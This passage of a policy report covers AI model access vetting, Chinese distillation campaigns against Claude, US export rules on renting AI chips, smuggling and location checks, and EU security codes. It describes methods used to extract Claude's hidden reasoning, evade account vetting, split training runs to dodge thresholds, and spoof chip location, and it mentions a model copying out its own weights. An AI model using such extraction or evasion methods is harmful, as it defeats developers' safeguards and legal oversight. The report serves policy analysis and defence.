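The list includes no check on who owns the applicant. A registration number shows that a company exists, but not who controls it. The published requirements also include no independent check of the security controls an applicant reports. For Specialized Access, however, Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth together with the US government.

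### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI set up a programme for vetted users in February 2026, which it described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and in April it added tiers in which stricter verification unlocked more powerful models. It wanted to get its tools to as many defenders as it could while keeping attackers out. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the programme with Anthropic's much narrower rollout of Mythos Preview.

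OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, has had a Blue tier and a higher Red tier since August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI released the programme's most capable model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. To use it, an organisation needs Red access and a separate approval, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*. It must also use single sign-on and multifactor login. OpenAI began with a select group of Red customers and plans to admit the rest later.

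OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's cyber abilities as Critical, the top category in its Preparedness Framework. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that in the company's tests, the model reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and wrote working attack code for 948 of them, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same tools.

The two companies have roughly swapped access policies since April. Anthropic now takes applications from individuals for its strongest cyber model, while OpenAI limits its own to part of its highest access tier. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, so OpenAI can withhold it without affecting the general model. Mythos is Fable with some safeguards lifted, so only those safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's abilities.

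### How vetted customers turn out to be someone else

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most involved ordinary accounts, and the company found no misuse of Mythos. That is mildly encouraging for vetting, but the period ended before the programme opened to individuals. The report also doesn't cover every lapse, since the contractors' stolen key had given access to Mythos Preview to people nobody had vetted for it.

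Resellers are the most common problem. One account seemed to belong to a single user in the United States but was passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Checking the account holder's identity would have revealed nothing about that customer. Anthropic bans account holders from serving clients without approval, but this addresses the problem only if the company can tell one user's traffic from another's.

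Stolen keys defeat vetting because the thief is treated as the customer who owns the key. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group stole AI keys from the systems of companies they had broken into, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The Cyber Verification Program requires keys to expire within seven days, which would have shortened the use of that key by at least two weeks, unless the thief could also get the replacements. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow such keys.

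A false purpose is hard to spot when the applicant also does the work they describe. One of the attackers said they had earned bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies they had also broken into and extorted. Defense Access is open to people who earn bug bounties, so this attacker would have looked like a good candidate on paper.

Conversations with a model may also not reveal the user's purpose. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. Its instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-playing service. In biology, Claude helped researchers in state-backed programmes redesign toxins that could become medicines or weapons, which the filters were designed to allow. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only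 to trusted users. But some of these researchers belonged to real institutes and may have described their work honestly. To vet them, Anthropic would have to decide whether to support their institute's research at all, which an identity check cannot settle.

### Distillation

A customer can copy a model by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Researchers use distillation legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Anthropic also doesn't offer its models in China, so Chinese companies that want Claude's answers need false or borrowed accounts.

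Anthropic says it has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February 2026. It gives the volume for five.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
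| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

The Alibaba-linked operators wanted the reasoning Claude produces before an answer because it is especially useful for training. They added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning in full. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 each, which is a lot for a person typing but not for a business that runs software through Claude.

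Moonshot's accounts were even less conspicuous. According to Anthropic, the company secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. In one ten-day period, it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. Spread evenly, that is fewer than six requests per account per day, so no sensible per-account limit would have caught it.

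The other two developers went through other companies instead of attacking Anthropic's service directly. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. MiniMax set up a shell company, with no visible link to itself, that sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic believes the shell company's purpose was to collect the conversations. Checks on who owns a customer are meant to detect this kind of company.

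These are Anthropic's own attributions, and it competes with the companies it names. The totals are also a poor measure of how much ability anyone copied. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Still, 151 million is about 15,000 times the 10,000 transcripts that Anthropic treats as enough for a successful attack, so the conclusion would hold even if the count were far too high.

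### What the defenses achieve and what they cost

Anthropic looks for patterns that connect accounts to a reselling network, and tries to trace the network to one organisation so that it can ban all the accounts together. It may demand identity documents from an account's holder if the account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. These measures make an attack harder but don't end it. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

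Another defense makes the answers less valuable. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, with a coded reference that the service can use to look up the full version later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the reference, opening a new session and inducing Claude to turn the reference back into the full text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new developer accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to make the model reveal its reasoning.

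Anthropic hasn't published the share of attempts that these defenses stop. One developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Claude or its filters rejected the vast majority, but the developer then used the few that worked in a larger attack. A high rejection rate therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can try thousands of times and needs only one method to work.

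The evidence is better for strong safeguards on a particular subject. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up when the filters spoiled its results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a leading model from another US company because it judged their safeguards weaker. The filters protected Fable but did not stop Zhipu from targeting other models. Vetting customers may work even better, since Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which the public could use.

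Almost all of this depends on reading what customers send. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. Anthropic introduced the same rule for Fable in June, and admitted then that it "carries real costs for us with customers". A hospital or law firm may have promised its own clients that no supplier would store their information. Forrester also warns that a government may be able to see data kept for safety monitoring.

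The distillation cases show how much such monitoring can reveal. Anthropic saw working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage uploaded by a user it linked to the Chinese army. Both came from customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek, who did not know their requests were going to Anthropic.

Some customers are already exempt from data retention and can remain so. For others, Anthropic plans to run automatic checks on data held in the customer's own storage. Anthropic found that researchers tied to hostile states had abused accounts with no data retention, so an exemption needs at least as much vetting as access to the model.

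### Whether holding a model back is worth it

The best argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI had GPT-6 Cyber five months later. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 per cent on a cybersecurity benchmark and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 per cent, although the two companies ran different tasks.

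A head start helps only if people use it to repair software. Anthropic says that confirming, reporting and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. When it announced the expansion of Glasswing, it gave the number of flaws partners had found but not the number they had fixed. Judging whether the head start worked requires the number fixed, because any flaw left open will still be there when attackers get a similar model.

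Restricting access also lets a few companies decide who is well defended. Anthropic chose all of the roughly 200 organisations that had Mythos in June. Since the export order, the US government has also had a say, so a foreign electricity company's access to the strongest defensive tools may depend on US officials. Large technology firms, including some that sell security products, got access first, and their smaller competitors had to wait.

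Those left out include many volunteers who maintain open-source software. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford it, while the maintainers they rely on face large numbers of automatically discovered flaws. Secrecy rules made this worse at first. In May, US Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop a company from warning others about urgent dangers, and Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had loosened its rules on sharing findings. Anthropic has since opened Defense Access to individual maintainers and promised $35 million in credits for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). The credits cover the cost of running the model, but volunteers still need time to check the flaws it reports.

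Publishing the weights would remove most of these complaints. Maintainers could use the model without anyone's approval, no supplier would keep their data, and no government could switch it off overnight, as happened in June. But attackers would get the same model on the same day, without the developer's controls. For a model that can write working attack code for hundreds of Linux flaws, that risk outweighs the benefits while most of those flaws remain unpatched. The case for publishing gets stronger as the flaws are fixed, or once someone else publishes an equally capable model.

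Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, could make restricted abilities freely available sooner. Anthropic says that Moonshot, which publishes the weights of models such as Kimi K3, collected Claude's reasoning to train its models. Safeguards don't carry over in distillation. If enough of Claude's ability does carry over, much of what a company withholds by vetting every customer for its best model may still become free to download.

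## Controlling who may buy and rent advanced chips

A company can train a large model on chips it buys and installs in its own data centre or on chips it rents over the internet, and the training works the same way in both cases. Until November 2026, however, US export rules required a Chinese developer to get a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips, but not to rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

### Why renting stayed legal

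Export rules cover goods, software and technical information that cross a border or change hands. Someone who rents a chip remotely receives none of these, only the results of running their program and data on it. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued an opinion that supplying computing capacity this way fell outside its rules. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Both decisions came before the US first restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022.

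BIS then tightened the rules on buying. Since November 2023, advanced chips have needed a licence if they are for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever that company operates, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. A Chinese developer could no longer buy chips through a subsidiary in Singapore without a licence, but a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could still buy the same chips and rent them to that developer. When BIS restated the requirement in May 2026, genuine data centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

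Many of the data centres that served Chinese companies were in Southeast Asia, according to *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (Wright, 2026). A Wall Street Journal investigation, discussed in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), found that Malaysian sites had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that most of what the newspaper described was a system the US government had chosen. The history supports this, since BIS had twice stated its position on renting and left it in place while it rewrote the rules on buying.

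The government had also made buying somewhat easier. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse applications to sell certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. Officials now review these applications case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include proof of sufficient US supply, third-party testing in the United States, know-your-customer checks and safeguards on remote access.

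### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) that the bureau issued the 132-page rule without the usual notice and comment period. According to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. The rule and the announcement both use "super intelligence" where most people would write "artificial intelligence".

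The rule still controls chips, not the rental service itself. Anyone who exports chips, re-exports them between foreign countries, or transfers them within one needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to give a covered customer a significant amount of computing power.

| Part of the rule | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Chips | Advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory |
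| Data centres | Any location, provided that the chips are exported, re-exported or transferred abroad |
| Customers | Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China |
| Amount | More than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, in one data centre or several linked ones |
| Exempt use | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies |

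The arms embargo list has more than 20 countries, and for export purposes China includes Hong Kong. If a customer's ultimate parent is in a listed country, it does not matter where the customer itself is registered.

#### What counts as significant

Total processing performance (TPP) combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. It is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

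989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The threshold therefore works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The threshold is about 330 chips for Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. This is small compared with the largest training clusters. A developer limited to 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount that several US state laws use to define a frontier model. The threshold is low enough to cover serious research and large commercial services as well as frontier training.

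An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing one customer's chips between two buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies across linked data centres, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data so that they operate as one. The law firm advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power for covered customers separate from the rest. It is safer to add together the computing power of all covered customers at linked sites than to assume that each has its own allowance of 12 million.

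#### What a provider has to check

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. Under US export law, a company counts as knowing something if it is aware that the thing is highly probable, and officials can infer this awareness if the company deliberately avoids the facts. A provider therefore gains no protection by not asking who owns a customer.

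The rule also covers changes of use and indirect access, such as access through resellers. If a data centre bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks and later starts renting them to a Chinese developer above the threshold, its owner, operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence at that point, even if the original sale was checked.

| Question for the customer | Sign that the provider should investigate |
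| --- | --- |
| Where are your headquarters and your ultimate parent's? | The company is new, or its owners are other companies with no clear business |
| Who can direct how you use the chips? | Instructions or payments come from a company outside the contract |
| Will anyone else use them? | The customer sells computing power but won't name its own customers |
| How many chips do you need, across all our sites? | Related companies each order just below the threshold |
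| What will you run? | A customer that claims the recommender exemption has no shop or platform of matching size |

The recommender exemption will be hard to enforce because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day. To know how the chips are being used, the provider has to rely on what the customer reports or inspect the customer's software closely, which many customers will not allow.

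#### How to get a licence

The exporter applies to BIS for a new shipment, and the owner or operator of the data centre usually applies for a change of use. BIS consults other departments and reviews applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or refusal. An application will be stronger if it shows who owns the customer, how much computing power the customer will get, what the customer will run and how the provider would notice a change.

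Providers that were already serving covered customers above the threshold must hold a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Having applied by then is not enough. The penalty gives the rule its force because a foreign data centre might ignore an American order about chips it already has, but it will also need the next generation of American chips.

Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whoever the customer is, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement, subject to reporting. Suppose a Malaysian operator wants to buy 1,000 H100s and rent them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese developer. The shipment needs a licence both because of its destination and because the customer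 would get about 15.8 million TPP. If the operator rents only 700 of the chips to that customer (about 11.1 million TPP), just the destination requirement remains. An American operator renting out all 1,000 would need a licence only because of the customer.

The rule also makes it harder for designers in restricted countries to have their own advanced chips made abroad instead of buying Nvidia's, because it leaves them fewer ways to convince a foreign factory that a chip is not meant for AI data centres. It includes a warning that governments that tolerate evasion may themselves face import restrictions or tighter export rules.

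### Effects and objections

Chinese developers probably face a delay more than a complete stop. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres. Developers may also move training to China and run finished models abroad, according to *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name. That division makes sense under the threshold because a training run needs thousands of chips working together, while a developer can serve customers from many separate groups of a few hundred.

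One large remaining gap is that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out. The rule does not cover these chips because they are never exported, and its "in-country" transfers are transfers within a foreign country. Congress could close this gap with a law that covers remote access directly. The Remote Access Security Act had already passed the House by November, according to *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026).

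The commercial disruption began well before the February deadline. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Nanos and colleagues add that banks have paused related loans and that some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the firm puts delayed or cancelled AI cloud business at $12.58 billion. That figure includes sales that companies may still make, so it overstates the permanent damage.

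Companies have until 19 January 2027 to submit formal comments. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues. An operator may not know whether two sites that exchange backups form a "unified whole", which can determine whether it needs a licence.

The rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre deals involving Chinese customers are also disputed. The law firm calls them "significant but contestable". A company that rented out chips before November can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and it has a good case if its customer had no part in buying the chips. Its case is weaker if a Chinese customer in effect arranged the purchase and the data centre was a front.

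Patel and colleagues support some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones harm American interests. The strongest version of this concern is that a Malaysian data centre, for example, has a reason to buy Chinese chips if it can't count on getting Nvidia ones. The US then loses both the sale and its influence over how the data centre uses the chips. The harm depends on how good and how plentiful Chinese chips become. The exception for American companies limits the harm in the five named countries but puts local operators at a disadvantage.

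### Two earlier proposals

Before the customer checks in the November rule, the Commerce Department had proposed in January 2024 that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers much as banks do. Providers and their foreign resellers would have collected each customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, verified who it was, and identified the people who owned it. They would also have reported foreign customers who used their services to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

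The proposal rested on a January 2021 presidential order covering identity checks and an October 2023 order that added the reporting of AI training, with an initial threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, before the department had made the proposal final. The November rule now requires providers to find out who ultimately owns their customers, as the proposal would have, but for a narrower purpose. It does not include the proposal's general duty to report large training runs.

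The draft went further than the November rule by covering foreign customers from every country and data centres inside the United States, the gap that Nanos and colleagues describe. But unlike the November rule, it applied only to American providers and their resellers, so a customer who didn't want to answer questions could rent from a foreign company.

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 was far more ambitious. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, largely exempted close allies, and limited how many chips most other countries could import. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), the rule aimed to keep advanced models from malicious actors while giving secure and responsible foreign buyers access to models and large clusters of chips.

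Data centre operators could win advance approval as "validated end users", which would let them import chips without a licence for each shipment. In return they had to meet baseline security obligations, which were due to start in January 2026 according to Hogan Lovells. A country that received enough chips to train a frontier model would therefore also have had to protect the model's weights from theft, under standards the US could check.

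The diffusion rule also put model weights under export control for the first time. It covered only the closed (unpublished) weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Industry and allied governments protested, and on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS also promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The original rule remained formally in place until the November 2026 rule withdrew it.

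| Part of the diffusion rule | Position since November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Worldwide licensing system for chips | Withdrawn; licences depend on the destination, the buyer and now the data centre's customers |
| Export classification for model weights | Withdrawn |
| Baseline security obligations for approved data centres | Never took effect, though BIS can attach conditions to individual licences |
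| Worldwide reach over advanced chips made abroad with US technology | Kept |
| Licence exception for manufacturing advanced chips | Kept |

A company may need a licence to send 1,000 chips to Malaysia, but the file of model weights that those chips would produce no longer has an export classification of its own. The file is worth more than the chips, but customs officers can inspect chips much more easily.

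### What a provider could see

The November rule depends on providers noticing what their customers are doing. The following hypothetical figures illustrate how visible a large training run would be to them.

Suppose that each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is about 40 per cent of an H100's rated maximum. Real training runs fall short of the maximum because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. To reach 10^26 operations, the developer needs

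10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

which is about 69 million chip-hours. The time this takes depends on the number of chips.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- |
| 760 | About 10 years |
| 10,000 | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |

A provider would easily notice such a customer. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $139 million. The customer would want all its chips close together on a very fast network because the chips must constantly exchange results. It would use them at a high, steady rate day and night, whereas a chatbot's traffic rises and falls with its users' waking hours. It would also regularly save a copy of the whole model, which the provider would see as a burst of writing to storage.

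The provider can see all of this without reading the customer's data. Encryption hides the content of the work but not the number of chips, the hours or the electricity. The provider can't tell whether the customer is running a language model or a weather model, or whether the name on the contract is the real customer's.

The developer can hide much of the pattern by splitting the work among providers. If it rents 1,000 chips from each of ten providers for 289 days, each provider sees 10^25 operations, a tenth of the total, and none reaches a reporting threshold of 10^26. The November rule would still apply to each, because 1,000 H100s exceed 12 million TPP. But if the developer used 14 providers, with about 714 chips at each, none would reach the 12 million TPP threshold either. The sites might count as linked if they worked as one system, but a provider that knew nothing about the other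 13 would have no reason to think its site was linked to any others.

This evasion slows training because chips in different cities exchange updates much more slowly than chips in one building. If the delays halved the rate of useful work, the run would take 579 days. A provider might also notice heavy, regular traffic to a competitor's data centre. It is far easier to split up other work, such as generating training data, testing variants of a design or answering customers' questions, because a developer can do it on separate groups of chips that rarely communicate. Thresholds based on the size of one site are therefore better at catching a single huge training run than the many smaller jobs that also go into a frontier model.

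Providers can look for customers that share owners, payment accounts or administrators, but each has only its own records. To see all of a run split across providers, someone would have to combine their records. Under the 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department could have combined the reports it received, but only for runs that an individual provider had recognised as large.

### Smuggling

Stricter rules on renting make smuggled chips more valuable, and smuggling was already substantial. Estimates vary widely because nobody can directly count the chips that get through. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, Grunewald and Fist put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

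Nanos and colleagues argue that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be 750,000 to a million chips, assuming each needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures.

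That explains how the gap can arise but not which servers are in it, because ordinary servers need no licence. Price is better evidence, since the servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If each server cost $400,000 and held eight AI chips, that would be 27,500 servers and 220,000 chips, which would need roughly 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts of power. The public figures are therefore evidence of large-scale smuggling, but they account for only about a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. For the rest, which may have arrived in earlier years or by other routes, the firm relies on data it sells to subscribers.

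Enforcement has been on a much smaller scale than the trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The department seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. The $160 million is about 1.5 per cent of the trade that Nanos and colleagues identify for 2026, although the periods differ.

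Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, shows why investigators have to distinguish smuggling from renting. Johnson reports that the company made deals for about $12 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and that some of these may have gone to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access. To prove smuggling, investigators would need to show that chips are missing from the data centres where they belong. Remote access would leave every chip in place, and before 19 November it could have been legal.

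### Checking where a chip is

An inspector can visit a data centre and count its chips, but visits are slow, and a dishonest owner can borrow chips for the day. Location verification is meant to establish a chip's approximate location over the internet, using the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. As in hardware attestation, the chip signs the number with its built-in secret key and sends it back. The landmark also measures the time between sending and receiving. Since the signal had to travel both ways,

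distance ≤ speed of light × delay ÷ 2.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks a chip that should be across the border in Johor, Malaysia, and gets a reply after 4 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light, 300,000 kilometres per second, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the real limit is probably nearer 400 kilometres. A reply from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, almost 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China.

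A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 kilometres, which includes both Johor and Beijing. The delay may be due to smuggling, a busy network or an indirect cable route. Because owners can add delay but can't remove it, the method can confirm that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away. It works well only with landmarks close to the data centres, and someone has to follow up on chips that reply late or not at all.

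The method also depends on each chip's key staying secret. A smuggler who extracts the key can leave a small computer near the landmark to sign the replies while the chip runs in China. Extracting a key is difficult, though, and a smuggler would have to repeat the work for thousands of chips. Disconnecting the chips from the internet is easier, so missed checks are the most important warning sign.

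Even a perfect location check has no effect on renting. A chip in Johor rented to a developer in Beijing passes every test because it is where its owner said it would be. Location checks can help stop smuggling, and the November rule's ownership checks deal with remote customers, so neither can replace the other.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software of this kind, but installation is optional, and smugglers will not install it. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for exported advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law. It would also require sellers to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

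The annual defense bill gives Congress its best chance to pass new chip controls this year, because it is one of the few large bills that pass every year. On 3 December 2026, lawmakers were still considering stricter controls for the bill and seeking President Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. Even if the controls include location checks, they would cover chips already abroad only if the chips' makers could add the feature through a software update and the owners installed it.

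## Writing a security policy that meets the law

Once a developer has decided which attackers to defend against and which controls to use, it has to write these decisions down in a policy that satisfies several governments. EU and California law already require this of the largest developers, and New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. One document can serve all four because their requirements overlap heavily. They differ most over theft. The EU's voluntary code specifies which attackers a developer must plan for and requires it to report stolen weights, while the state laws don't specify any attackers and require a theft to be reported only if somebody is hurt.

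### The EU's duty

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Act is relatively vague about how providers should carry out such duties. A voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail, but companies can show compliance with the Act in other ways.

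The European Commission published the final Code in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers model weights. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, so it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

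The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now request information, seek access to a model or recall it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

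The Commission does not appear to have publicly fined a developer or recalled a model in the first four months. It may be asking questions in private, and it may be short of staff. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years.

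### What became of SL3

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have required signatories to meet at least SL3 on RAND's scale or an equivalent, and then higher levels as the detailed measures specified. The final version doesn't require any RAND level. Instead, each signatory defines a Security Goal, which states the attackers its security is meant to stop. It must also tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, how far its measures align with relevant standards or guidance. The Code gives RAND's report as an example.

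The change is smaller than it looks, because the glossary still defines outside attackers much as RAND does. Every Security Goal must cover "non-state external threats". The glossary's definition of these matches RAND's description of outside attackers in OC3, the class that SL3 is meant to stop, except that the budget limit is €1 million instead of $1 million. The goal must also cover insiders, and the glossary's examples range from senior managers and researchers to a model that copies out its own weights.

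The final version dropped the explicit path to SL4 and SL5. Only the phrase "other expected threat actors" now covers states. A developer that expects a state to try to steal its model should name states in its goal, because leaving them out implies that it expects no such attempt.

Anthropic signed the Code, but its ASL-3 standard doesn't cover threats from insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights. A Security Goal with the same exclusion would be hard to reconcile with the Code's glossary. The full goal goes to the AI Office but not to the public, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's goal is broader than ASL-3.

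### Drafting the policy

A developer could write the policy in the following order. Most of the measures come from the Code's Appendix 4, and a policy that includes them will also cover the subject of weight security under the state laws.

1. Define which models the policy protects. Under the Code, protection lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it covers a model that customers use through a service. California's law refers to "unreleased model weights" without defining the phrase, so the policy should state that hosted models count. The Code exempts any model less capable than one that anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.
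2. Describe the attackers by their staff, time, budget and starting access. List any that the policy doesn't aim to stop.
3. Account for every copy of the weights. A secure register lists each device and location that stores them, and an alert goes off if someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage. The weights stay encrypted in storage and in transit, and machines decrypt them only into temporary memory.
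4. Limit who and what can use the weights. The company authorises specific people and software and rechecks the list at least every six months. Its security team reviews software that can reach the weights, and limits on output make copying slow.
5. Prepare for insiders. The company runs background checks on employees and contractors who have access to the weights or might reasonably get it, and periodically tests staff integrity. It also keeps models in sandboxes and checks training data for signs of tampering.
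6. Test the result. Red teams attack the system, members of the public can earn rewards for reporting flaws, and a security team monitors alerts and responds to break-ins. Outside reviewers step in where the company lacks expertise.
7. Name the people responsible, and set the deadlines for reporting incidents and updating the policy.

A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change to the AI Office. It can also phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. The words "as appropriate" give it more freedom to do less, and they apply to confidential computing, red-teaming and outside reviews, which are among the more expensive measures.

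A company can satisfy the seventh step by dividing responsibility as the Code describes. A board committee oversees the risks. The executives who run research and products manage the risks their work creates, and another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them. That executive must not also run research or product development, since someone who wants to launch a model has a reason to find its security adequate. An internal auditor or someone similar gives the board assurance that the system works. Smaller companies may use a simpler arrangement.

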